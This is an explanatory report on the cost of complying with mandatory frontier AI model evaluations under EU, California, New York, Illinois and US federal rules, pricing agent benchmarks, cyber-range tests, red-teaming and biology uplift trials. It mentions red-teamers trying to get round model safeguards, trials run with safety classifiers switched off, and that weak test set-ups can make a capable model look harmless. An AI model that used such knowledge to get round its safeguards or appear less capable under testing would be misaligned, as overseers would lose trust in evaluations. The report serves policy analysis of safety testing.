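# The Cost of Complying with Mandatory Frontier Model Evaluations

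## What counts as the cost of a mandated evaluation?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations measure ordinary skills like programming. Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for example by giving useful advice on a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Testers might ask the model expert-level questions, have it try to break into a mock computer network, or compare how well novices plan a laboratory task with and without its help.

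The developer's own staff run most of these tests. Some developers also bring in external evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR. Several governments also test models through safety institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine sets of frontier AI rules, reports that by mid-2026 CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release.

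Developers began evaluating frontier models voluntarily. The European Union and several US states have since written related requirements into law, usually for models whose training computation exceeds a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations on a computer). Supporters have estimated the cost of these requirements at about one percent of the investment in a model, or less, while opponents have said the burden would hold back the industry. Some of this gap is real disagreement, but much of it arises because people are counting different costs.

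### Testing, publishing, reporting and being audited

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP falls into this category. It leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes the Code's requirement that independent external evaluators test a new model in addition to the company's own staff. The Code allows exceptions, for instance when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show compliance some other way and may face more requests for information.

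A transparency duty requires a developer to tell the public or a regulator what it does. California's SB 53 mostly imposes duties of this kind. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new model that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law prescribes no particular test, but it makes a developer's framework commitments binding, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that lists specific evaluations in its framework therefore creates a testing duty for itself, which costs less to meet if the commitments are vaguer.

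California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. The cost of incident reporting comes from monitoring and legal work, and depends little on how many tests the developer ran before release.

Audits cause the most confusion. From 2028, Illinois SB 315 will require every large developer to hire an independent third-party auditor each year. METR, which keeps a reference guide to these laws, reads this as a procedural audit. On that reading, the auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, but does not judge whether the models are safe. CSIS discusses the same clause under the heading of third-party evaluations and calls it a hard obligation. METR's reading is closer to the text of the statute. The distinction affects the cost because an auditor mainly needs records and interviews, while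 an external evaluator needs access to the model, compute to run it, and weeks of expert time. Pricing the Illinois audit as an external evaluation will therefore overstate its cost, and pricing the EU duty as paperwork will greatly understate the cost of that duty.

### What the money buys

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo from a nonprofit, is an early attempt to itemize the cost of complying with a draft of the EU law. The largest costs are for people's work. The memo counts researchers, lawyers and operations staff for internal evaluations, daily fees for outside experts, the developer's staff who support those experts, a flat fee for the evaluating body, and the possible cost of a second evaluation if the model fails the first. It also includes technical documentation and a quality management system, which is the set of written procedures a company uses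 to check its own compliance.

Some costs are missing from that list. Testers have to run the model, often thousands of times and on long tasks, which uses computing power the company could have sold or used for research. They also need secure test environments, because the Code of Practice may give evaluators access to a model's internal activity, or to a version with most of its safeguards removed, and developers don't want either to leak. Illinois lets developers insist that auditors work on site and copy nothing, which protects secrets but slows the audit.

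Delay is the hardest item to price. The Code recommends that evaluators get at least twenty business days with a model before release. If the company needs that time anyway to prepare its product, the delay costs nothing. If the model would otherwise be earning revenue, the delay could cost more than all the testers' salaries. Fines are not a cost of compliance, since a developer pays them for breaking the law.

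These items also recur at different rates. Building a test environment and writing the first framework are largely one-off costs. An audit comes round every year. Running the full test suite is a cost per model, and repeating some of it on a model already in use is a cost per retest. The Code asks for external evaluation of a developer's most capable models at least every six months, so retests are already part of the European bill. Over a period of T years the total is:

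Total cost = F + (A × T) + (M × m) + (R × r)

Here F is the one-off cost, A the yearly cost, M the number of new models at a cost of m each, and R the number of retests at a cost of r each. In an invented example, setup costs 6 million, maintenance costs 1 million a year, two new models a year cost 2 million each, and four retests a year cost half a million each. The first year then costs 13 million and the second costs 7 million. With forty retests a year instead of four, the second year costs 25 million at the same price per retest. An estimate that covers testing one model once leaves out the cost of retesting, which could grow fastest.

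### Compared with what?

Suppose a company already spends 10 million on testing a model, and a new law requires tests that cost 11 million. The law costs the company 1 million. Economists call this the incremental cost, which is the amount the company would not have spent without the law. Quoting the full 11 million would overstate the law's cost by including work the company was going to do anyway.

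The Future Society followed this logic, counting only staff beyond the testing teams it assumed every affected company already had. Its count depends heavily on that assumption. In May 2024, twenty leading AI companies signed the voluntary Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include assessing the risks of their models. Yet CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Some of the others may have tested without reporting it, but no one could safely assume that the whole industry was already doing such testing.

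People can agree on the price of the tests and still dispute the baseline. Suppose a law requires 11 million of testing, and a company promised 10 million but spends only 2 million. The law costs the company 1 million if the baseline is its promise, but 9 million if the baseline is its actual spending. A company that keeps its promise might have dropped it later without the law, perhaps because a competitor was releasing models faster. If its spending would have fallen to 4 million, the law costs 7 million from then on. If rising capabilities would have pushed its budget to 12 million anyway, the law costs nothing. Some companies may also have made promises partly to head off legislation, in which case part of their "voluntary" spending is itself a response to regulation.

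The cost of a mandated evaluation should be measured against what the company would have spent without the law. Nobody can observe that amount, so an estimate should at least state which substitute it uses. Those who defend a testing duty as nearly free because companies already do the work must also accept that it adds very little testing today. Its value would then lie in stopping companies from cutting back and in bringing those that test too little up to standard.

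### Divided by what?

Costs are usually stated as percentages, and the choice of denominator can change them more than any disagreement about salaries. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, is a useful example because several researchers have estimated its cost.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates training costs in more than one way. The first method counts only the energy and the hardware value used up in the final training run. At the paper's depreciation rate, chips keep about 72 percent of their value after a year, so a ninety-day run uses up roughly 8 percent. This amortized cost comes to $40 million for GPT-4, while buying the hardware outright cost an estimated $800 million. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice the amortized cost on average.

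Another method covers the full cost of developing a model. It multiplies the computing cost of the final training run by 1.2 to 4 to allow for experiments, failed attempts, fine-tuning and evaluation, then adds the cost of research staff, which made up 29 to 49 percent of the total for the four models studied. Applying the factor to GPT-4's $40 million gives roughly $48 million to $160 million before staff. The cost of some testing is therefore already included in the total used as the denominator.

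The Future Society instead divided the cost of compliance by total investment, which it estimated at about €457 million for GPT-4. That figure counts chips and other hardware at their purchase price, a year of labor, and energy. The Future Society argued that capital is the real bottleneck, because frontier developers often have to acquire their own chips. It also argued that compliance is itself an investment.

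The table below divides two sums by each denominator: the incremental 1 million from the example above and the gross 11 million. (For the row in euros, read both sums as euros.)

| Denominator | Amount | 1 million | 11 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, final training run, amortized | $40 million | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4, total investment | €457 million | 0.22% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4, hardware purchase | $800 million | 0.13% | 1.4% |
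| OpenAI, computation for research and development, 2024 | $5 billion | 0.02% | 0.22% |
| Anthropic, operating expenses, 2025 | $12.65 billion | 0.008% | 0.09% |

For GPT-4 alone, the same law could be said to cost 27.5 percent or 0.13 percent, and neither figure contains an arithmetical mistake.

The right denominator depends on the question. Cottier and colleagues recommend purchase cost for judging barriers to entry and financial risk, and amortized cost for judging the economics of training and deploying models over time. A testing cost that recurs with every model is better compared with the amortized cost of developing that model, because the chips are reused to train the next one. The Future Society charges the whole chip purchase to a single model and acknowledges leaving out the chips' remaining value. Its percentages therefore understate recurring testing costs relative to development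 costs. Its argument about capital is stronger for a newcomer deciding whether to enter the market.

The final training run is also a poor denominator because it accounts for only a minority of spending on research and development compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final runs of released models made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on such compute in 2024. The shares for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai were 22.6 and 12.3 percent. An evaluation's cost is therefore roughly four to ten times smaller as a percentage of all R&D compute spending than as a percentage of spending on final runs. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars for each.

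Comparing the cost of an evaluation with a company's annual spending gives the smallest percentages, and they go out of date quickly. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's draft prospectus lists operating expenses of $12.65 billion for 2025, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Such a comparison shows whether the company can afford the tests, but it is little help in judging whether a particular model is still worth releasing, and it doesn't apply to smaller firms. A cost of $1 million is 0.02 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computation in 2024 and 0.7 percent of MiniMax's $141 million.

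Companies can also influence the development cost against which an evaluation's cost is compared. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, point to DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of the more powerful model from which DeepSeek-V3 had learned. A $1 million test would look like a surcharge of more than 16 percent on the reported figure. Casper and colleagues want developers to count everything they spend on a project's technical work, except human labor and hardware purchases. They also exclude activities that only reduce risks to society, such as testing for national security risks. They are concerned with laws that apply above a certain development cost. If testing counted toward the threshold, a developer could stay below it by testing less.

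### Developers and the state

A government that requires tests must also pay to read reports, investigate incidents and enforce the rules. If it has a safety institute, it must pay for testers and computers too. When CAISI examines a model before release, the developer provides access and some staff time, and taxpayers fund the examiners. Shifting testing from companies to government can therefore lower developers' compliance costs without lowering the total cost to society.

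Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover a proportionate share of the cost of administering SB 315. These fees are a compliance cost for the developers but income for the state, so anyone adding up the cost to society should count them only once.

### The instruments

The newest US federal measure is hard to classify as either voluntary or compulsory. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, directs the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities that determines which models count as "covered frontier models" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of early access. A separate clause rules out mandatory licensing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*, but TechTarget questions how voluntary the arrangement will be for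 companies that sell to federal agencies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalized the framework in August. It had not been published by October 13, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it was unclear which models the framework covers.

| Instrument | Date and status | Who must comply | Is testing itself compulsory? |
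|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP costing at least $100 million, and of some fine-tuned versions | It would have been, as a risk assessment, with outside audits |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024; voluntary | Twenty signatory companies | No |
| EU AI Act | Duties apply since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Yes, by internal or external testers |
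| EU Code of Practice | In use since August 2025; optional to sign | Signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | Yes, with external evaluators, subject to exceptions |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Risk assessment under the developer's own framework; no prescribed tests |
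| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; in force from January 2027 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 | As SB 53 | As SB 53, plus a yearly procedural audit |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Signed June 2026; framework unpublished in mid-October | Nobody; open to developers of "covered frontier models" | No |

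## What does it cost to test one frontier model?

Computation is the best documented cost of testing a model. Developers sell access by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word, so anyone can estimate the computing cost of a test by multiplying the number of tokens it uses by the listed price. Few testers publish what they pay for people, laboratories and secure computers, although these usually cost more.

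### Computation

Many current tests involve agents, which are models that work through a task in steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine agent benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They made 21,730 runs, each one attempt at one task, at an average of $1.84 per run. The total comes to about $4,400 per model.

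One model can cost far more to test than the average. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists the cheapest and most expensive runs on seven of the nine benchmarks, and the most expensive ones add up to about $7,400. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of the web-browsing benchmark because they expected that run to cost about $20,000. None of the nine benchmarks tests for dangerous capabilities, so these prices are only a guide to what agent tests cost in general.

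PaperBench comes closer to what regulators worry about. OpenAI built it to measure whether an agent can replicate published machine-learning research, which is relevant to the risk that AI systems will speed up their own development. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) estimated in *PaperBench* that OpenAI's o1 model used $400 of computation per paper, or $8,000 for all twenty. Grading each attempt with a second model costs about $66, which brings the total to $9,320. That excludes the graphics processor each attempt occupies for up to 12 hours. Twelve hours per attempt at Hugging Face's rate of $1.50 an hour adds $360, for a total of roughly $9,700, slightly more than the $9,500 Hugging Face quotes.

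The cost also depends on the grader. Human experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt. Using o1 as the grader would cost $830 per paper instead of $66, with almost no gain in accuracy. Grading would then cost twice as much as the attempts.

A question list is cheaper because the model reads each question once and answers it once. An agent reads its instructions, takes a step, and then reads everything again together with the result of that step. If each of n steps adds k tokens, the model reads this many in total:

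k + 2k + … + nk = k × n(n + 1) / 2

An agent that rereads its earlier work at every step reads 210,000 tokens over twenty steps of 1,000 tokens each, compared with 20,000 for twenty separate questions of the same length. Providers usually charge less for text the model has just read, which narrows the gap in cost. Many agents also need rented machines to work on, and some tasks require them to train a small model.

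Some agent tests are still cheap. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents that help with everyday tasks, puts each model through about 1,000 runs of twenty steps. It estimates the cost at $50 to $500 per model and $1,500 for seven models, but these figures don't match its own inputs. It assumes that each model reads 100 million tokens and writes 50 million, and it lists Claude Haiku 4.5 at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. At those prices, testing Haiku costs $1,050 rather than the published $500, and the same calculation for all seven models gives about $2,400. Even $1,050 is only about the cost of a day of an engineer's time.

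The software around the model, or scaffold, supplies the prompts and tools and controls when the agent stops. It can affect the cost of testing as much as the model does. Hugging Face cites a $22,000 series of tests in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold with the agent's configuration. On the web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues paid $171 to test GPT-5 with one scaffold and $1,577 to test Claude Sonnet 4 with another, and the cheaper combination scored two percentage points higher. Because the models also differed, the scaffold can't explain the whole ninefold gap. If a law names a benchmark without specifying the scaffold, both the cost and the result will depend on which scaffold is used, and a poor one can make a capable model look harmless.

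These are all list prices. A developer testing its own model pays only to run its chips, though it cannot use that capacity for other work during the tests.

### Repetition

Agents rarely behave the same way twice. Hugging Face cites results on a customer-service benchmark where performance fell from 60 percent in a single run to 25 percent when the agent had to succeed in all eight of eight runs. Doing every run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, or about $36,000 per model. Eight passes of PaperBench would cost about $75,000. Averaging eight runs reduces the random error from run-to-run variation by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight, so each further gain in precision costs more than the last.

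Testing for dangerous capabilities adds another reason to repeat. An attacker may need to succeed only once, so the evaluator wants to know whether the model can ever do the task. If the model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model succeeds at a task one time in ten, an evaluator has a 57 percent chance of seeing at least one success in eight attempts and needs 29 attempts to raise that chance to 95 percent. Even after ten straight failures, the evaluator can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the success rate is no higher than 26 percent. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts. An evaluator who had paid for only one attempt would probably have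 reported that the model could not complete the attack.

### Long cyber exercises

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the few available prices for dangerous capability tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes work with the testing company Irregular in which AISI let agents use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's attempts cost around $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's attempts ranged from under $1 to nearly $100.

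A lower token limit makes a test cheaper but can also understate what a model can do. Agents solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect by how long a skilled person would need for each task. With 2.5 million tokens, the limit AISI had used earlier, the newest models could complete cyber tasks of about 2 hours with 80 percent reliability. With 50 million, they could complete tasks of about 14 hours.

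A higher reasoning setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of the 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues, which seems to show the opposite. But their high setting gave Anthropic's models only 4,096 tokens for reasoning, while AISI varied the total allowance by tens of millions of tokens. More computation also seems to help mainly when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. On a healthcare benchmark, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual allowance.

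AISI's cyber suite contains 95 narrow tasks, according to Digital Watch. At an average of $10 per attempt, running the suite would cost $9,500, assuming ten attempts at each task. AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are mock networks that an agent must attack through a long chain of steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers two ranges, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack and an industrial control system that takes 7. AISI reports its results on each range out of ten attempts.

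Bowley's blog post *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* cites AISI's research, in which the best attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $80 and took around 10 hours. At that price, twenty attempts would cost $1,600. Anthropic's later Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token, and Bowley estimates $880 per attempt by assuming that it also used more tokens. However, AISI gave Mythos Preview a budget of 100 million tokens, the same number that the $80 attempt used. An estimate of about $400 per attempt therefore fits the published set-up better, which makes twenty attempts about $8,000.

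So a serious round of automated cyber tests costs a developer about $10,000 to $60,000 in computation, depending on the model. This range may rise, because the tests have to get longer as models improve. In AISI's tests, success rates rise by about the same amount each time the token allowance doubles, so each equal gain costs twice as much as the one before. AISI also cites a software benchmark on which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on work that would take an engineer weeks. At the estimated price for Mythos Preview of $4 per million tokens, a billion-token attempt would cost $4,000, and fifty such tasks with ten attempts each would cost $2 million.

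### Studies with human participants

A model that answers biology questions well may still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory, so testing whether it helps requires human participants. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe a large trial in which they asked 153 people with very little laboratory experience to carry out tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

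The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, in a laboratory equipped for moderately hazardous biological material. The organizers paid them by the hour, obtained ethics approval, blocked AI tools on the control group's computers, and kept the staff who judged the samples from knowing which group had produced them. METR (2026) puts the preparation at more than a year's work for a team of four and the cost at $1.9 million. That is about $12,400 per participant, or $84 for each hour a participant spent in the laboratory. The nonprofit Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, funded the trial, according to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

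The trial cost $1.9 million, but its result was inconclusive. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard calculation, assuming the same success rate in the control group, suggests that raising that chance to 80 percent would take roughly 630 participants, about four times as many. At the same cost per person, a trial of that size would cost $7.8 million, although a second trial could reuse much of the preparation.

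METR argues that cost is less of an obstacle than a shortage of people who can run such trials. It also points out that most of the cost is fixed, because adding another model is easy once the participants are in place. That is true if the new model joins the set that participants can choose from, as two models released partway through this trial did. But participants switched freely between models, so the trial could not assess any one of them separately. A law that required a separate result for every model would need a separate group of participants for each, and most of the saving would disappear. METR proposes running a shared trial about twice a year and relying on benchmarks for individual releases in between.

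Studies at a computer are simpler. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems that took up to 13 hours each. Ten worked through questions over two months, while most of the other 47 did one long programming task each. The paper gives no total price. If the ten worked full time, the study used at most about 3,800 hours of participants' time, which would cost $190,000 at an assumed $50 an hour including overheads.

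The novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without, a much larger effect than in the laboratory. The two studies measured different things, so both results can be right. But a regulator who accepted either kind of study would let the developer choose which question to answer. In this case the cheaper study produced the more alarming result, so developers wouldn't necessarily gain by choosing the cheaper one.

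Question lists also need people, because experts have to write them. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to create and a larger biology benchmark, LAB-Bench, $2.9 million. The virology test has 322 questions, so each cost about $1,240 to write and check. Running the finished list on a new model costs very little. But most benchmarks are useful only briefly, since models tend to overtake human experts on them within months. After that, the benchmark no longer helps to rule out a danger, and someone has to pay for a harder one.

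### Experts, baselines and secure computers

Red-teamers are experts who try to draw harmful help out of a model or get round its safeguards. Developers often describe this work in the system cards they release with new models, but there appears to be no published price for a complete exercise, so a rough figure has to come from hourly rates. Bowley uses $125 to $190 an hour for a security expert in the UK. At those rates, ten experts working for two weeks would cost between $100,000 and $152,000. Virologists who can judge whether a model's advice would actually help someone make a pathogen are scarcer and may charge more.

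A model's score is hard to interpret without a human baseline, which shows what skilled people achieve on the same tasks. For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues hired eight people who had or were pursuing PhDs in machine learning. They collected three attempts at each of four papers, and the best attempt ran to 48 hours. They did not publish the cost. Hugging Face reports that RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering, has a baseline of 71 expert attempts, each of which could last eight hours. At $150 an hour, 71 attempts of that length would cost about $85,000.

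Testers can reuse a human baseline for every later model, so it is a one-off cost, but that cost rises with the length of the tasks. Having three people attempt each of fifty week-long tasks would take 6,000 hours and cost $900,000.

Prices for secure test environments also seem to be unpublished. An environment for dangerous capability tests has to prevent leaks, keep the agent from reaching real networks, and stay stable for hours or days. Kapoor and colleagues give some idea of the engineering, although their tests involved no dangerous material. Setting up one benchmark could take them a person-week before they built shared software, which had to manage hundreds of virtual machines. Assuming two engineers at $6,000 per person-week, about six months of work would cost $300,000.

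### Two opposite price trends

Testing the newest models is getting more expensive, even though testing a model of a given ability is getting cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues measured both trends in *The Price of Progress* (2026, first released in 2025). They multiplied the number of tokens used in benchmark runs, as recorded by the research group Epoch AI, by the lowest token prices on offer. The prices came from copies of the website Artificial Analysis archived from April 2024 to November 2025.

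For the first trend, they fitted an equation of this form to each benchmark:

log(price of a run) = a + b × performance + c × time

The coefficient c gives the yearly change in price for a model of the same performance. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on graduate-level science questions and 11.7 on competition mathematics. The 90 percent confidence intervals are wide, at 2.4 to 11.5 for science and 5.3 to 25.9 for mathematics. On software repairs the factor was 4.7, but with only 13 data points the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price may have risen.

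For the second trend, Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of the benchmark run for the best-scoring model at each date. This cost rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. The two trends are compatible because new records take more computation. If a unit of computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next record needs a hundred times as many units, the record costs ten times more.

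The estimate for record-setting models is the weaker of the two because the paper's samples include only seven such models for the science questions and five each for mathematics and software. Large multiples can also start from very small sums. Among the best-value models, the median run of the science questions cost 8 cents. Across all models, including those that set no records, the average price of running the software benchmark stayed roughly constant.

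A legal duty to test frontier models falls on the newest ones, so the rising cost trend applies to a first test. The falling cost trend applies when someone tests another model of the same ability a year later, and it also determines who can afford to misuse that ability. Cottier, the lead researcher of the training-cost estimates, said in a 2025 talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, that thorough and timely evaluation might cost millions of dollars per year. He argued that the spending is worthwhile because a capability that only an expensive test can reveal today may soon be cheap enough for many people to use. He estimated that the price of using a given capability falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues find a slower decline, partly because they count the extra tokens that newer models use and partly because their data start later.

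### Low, middle and high prices

The contents of a full test suite depend on the law and the developer, so a single price would be misleading. The low price covers only automated tests, which three staff run over four weeks with existing software. In the middle case, the developer repeats the agent benchmarks eight times, pays the higher token price for cyber tests, hires ten red-teamers for two weeks, and has five staff working for four weeks. It also pays a third of the cost of one laboratory trial, which would be its share per model if three developers, each releasing two models a year, jointly funded two trials a year.

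The high case adds week-long agent tasks with new human baselines, thirty red-teamers for four weeks, a laboratory trial used only for this model, and fifteen staff for twelve weeks. Red-teamers and baseline participants cost $150 an hour throughout, and testing staff cost $6,000 a week.

| Item | Low | Middle | High | Sourced or assumed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine agent benchmarks | $4,400 | $35,600 | $35,600 | Sourced: Kapoor and colleagues; one pass or eight |
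| PaperBench | $9,300 | $74,600 | $74,600 | Sourced: Starace and colleagues; one pass or eight |
| Cyber tasks and ranges | $11,100 | $55,500 | $55,500 | Prices sourced: AISI, Bowley; attempts per narrow task and fivefold increase assumed |
| Biology question lists | $1,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 | Assumed |
| Week-long agent tasks | None | None | $2,000,000 | Tokens per attempt sourced: AISI; token price derived from Bowley; number of tasks and attempts assumed |
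| Red-teaming | None | $120,000 | $720,000 | Hourly rate sourced: Bowley; hours assumed |
| Laboratory trial | None | $633,000 | $1,900,000 | Cost sourced: METR; one-third share assumed |
| New human baselines | None | None | $900,000 | Assumed |
| Secure environment | None | $50,000 | $300,000 | Assumed |
| Testing staff | $72,000 | $120,000 | $1,080,000 | Assumed |
| **Total** | **$97,800** | **$1,096,700** | **$7,073,700** | |
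| **Rounded, for later use** | **$100,000** | **$1 million** | **$7 million** | |

The prices are rounded to one significant figure because the inputs are rough. They are gross rather than incremental prices for one new model, and they exclude the costs of legal work, delay, and fixing any problems found in testing. METR's $400,000 investigation falls between the low and middle prices.

The laboratory trial makes up 58 percent of the middle price. Replacing the developer's share of that trial with a $190,000 computer-based study would lower the total to about $650,000, while paying for a whole trial would raise it to about $2.4 million. Computation accounts for only 16 percent of the middle price. Its share rises to 31 percent in the high price because of the week-long tasks.

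These shares also limit how fast the total can grow. If the cost of computation tripled in a year and other costs stayed the same, the middle price would rise from $1.1 million to $1.4 million. An 18-fold increase would raise it to about $4 million, with computation making up more than three-quarters of the bill.

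## What was SB 1047 said to cost, and what happened under the laws that followed?

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to test whether those models could cause catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Supporters had called the bill's requirements light, while opponents had warned that much of California's AI industry would close or move away. Neither the legislature's analysis in June nor the opponents' economic report in August gave a price for a single test.

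### What the bill required

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million, and some fine-tuned versions of them. No such model was known to exist when lawmakers debated the bill. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June hearing, estimated that the most advanced models of the time were trained with about a tenth of that much computation.

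Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol. SB 1047 would have required the protocol to include a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause such harm and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Every year it would have had to review the protocol, hire an independent auditor, and send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance.

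The bill did not specify which tests to run, so a developer could have chosen cheap or expensive ones as long as it took "reasonable care". But a court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared its protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. If one company had adopted an expensive test, its competitors might have felt obliged to adopt it too.

The cost of one clause in SB 1047 is hard to estimate because its wording is ambiguous. It would have required developers to reevaluate each year the "procedures, policies, protections, capabilities, and safeguards" they had implemented. If "capabilities" meant the developer's own, such as its ability to shut a model down, the review would mostly have been desk work. If it meant the model's capabilities, every covered model still in use would have needed a new test each year. With three such models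 and the middle price of $1 million per test, that would have added $3 million a year. The first reading fits the text better, because developers don't "implement" a model's dangerous capabilities.

Several duties changed between the June hearing and the final vote:

| Duty | Committee's text, June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" that the developer will not produce an unreasonably dangerous model | "Reasonable care" to avoid producing one |
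| Outside audit | From 2028, a certificate from an accredited auditor before release | From 2026, a yearly audit of compliance; no certificate before release |
| Yearly declaration | Certification under penalty of perjury, sent to a new Frontier Model Division | Signed statement, sent to the Attorney General |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the model's development cost excluding labor; 30 percent for later violations | 10 percent of the cost of the training computation; 30 percent for later violations; only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |

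*California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024) reports that Wiener substantially changed the bill on August 15 on advice from industry, dropping the Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury. Bringing the audits forward by two years made the bill more expensive, but removing the certificate may have saved developers more, because they can't release a model while waiting for a certificate but can earn money from it during a yearly audit.

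### "Not onerous"

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill's requirements "are not onerous". It pointed out that they applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train, and that developers had to be able to shut down only models they controlled. It also argued that the risk assessments resembled official guidelines and procedures that "developers already claim to implement".

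That last argument is about incremental cost, and it depends on whether the companies' claims were true. The committee had reason to doubt them, because its analysis opens with a letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who wrote that those companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". If developers were testing less than they claimed, the bill would have cost them more than the committee implied.

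None of the supporters the committee quoted estimated the cost of compliance. Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, mentioned $100 million, but only as the cost of developing a covered model. The Future Society, which had estimated the cost of the draft EU duties a year earlier, joined a letter of support, but the part the committee quoted contains no estimate for California.

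The table below gives a rough estimate based on the prices in the previous section. It assumes that a developer releases one covered model a year and employs two, five or fifteen people full time on the protocol, records and yearly statement, at $6,000 per person-week for fifty weeks. The low audit takes three auditors four weeks at $200 an hour, the middle one takes five auditors eight weeks at $300, and the high one takes ten auditors twelve weeks at $400.

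| Yearly cost | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing one new model | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $7,000,000 |
| Compliance staff (assumed) | $600,000 | $1,500,000 | $4,500,000 |
| Outside audit (assumed) | $96,000 | $480,000 | $1,920,000 |
| **Total** | **$796,000** | **$2,980,000** | **$13,420,000** |
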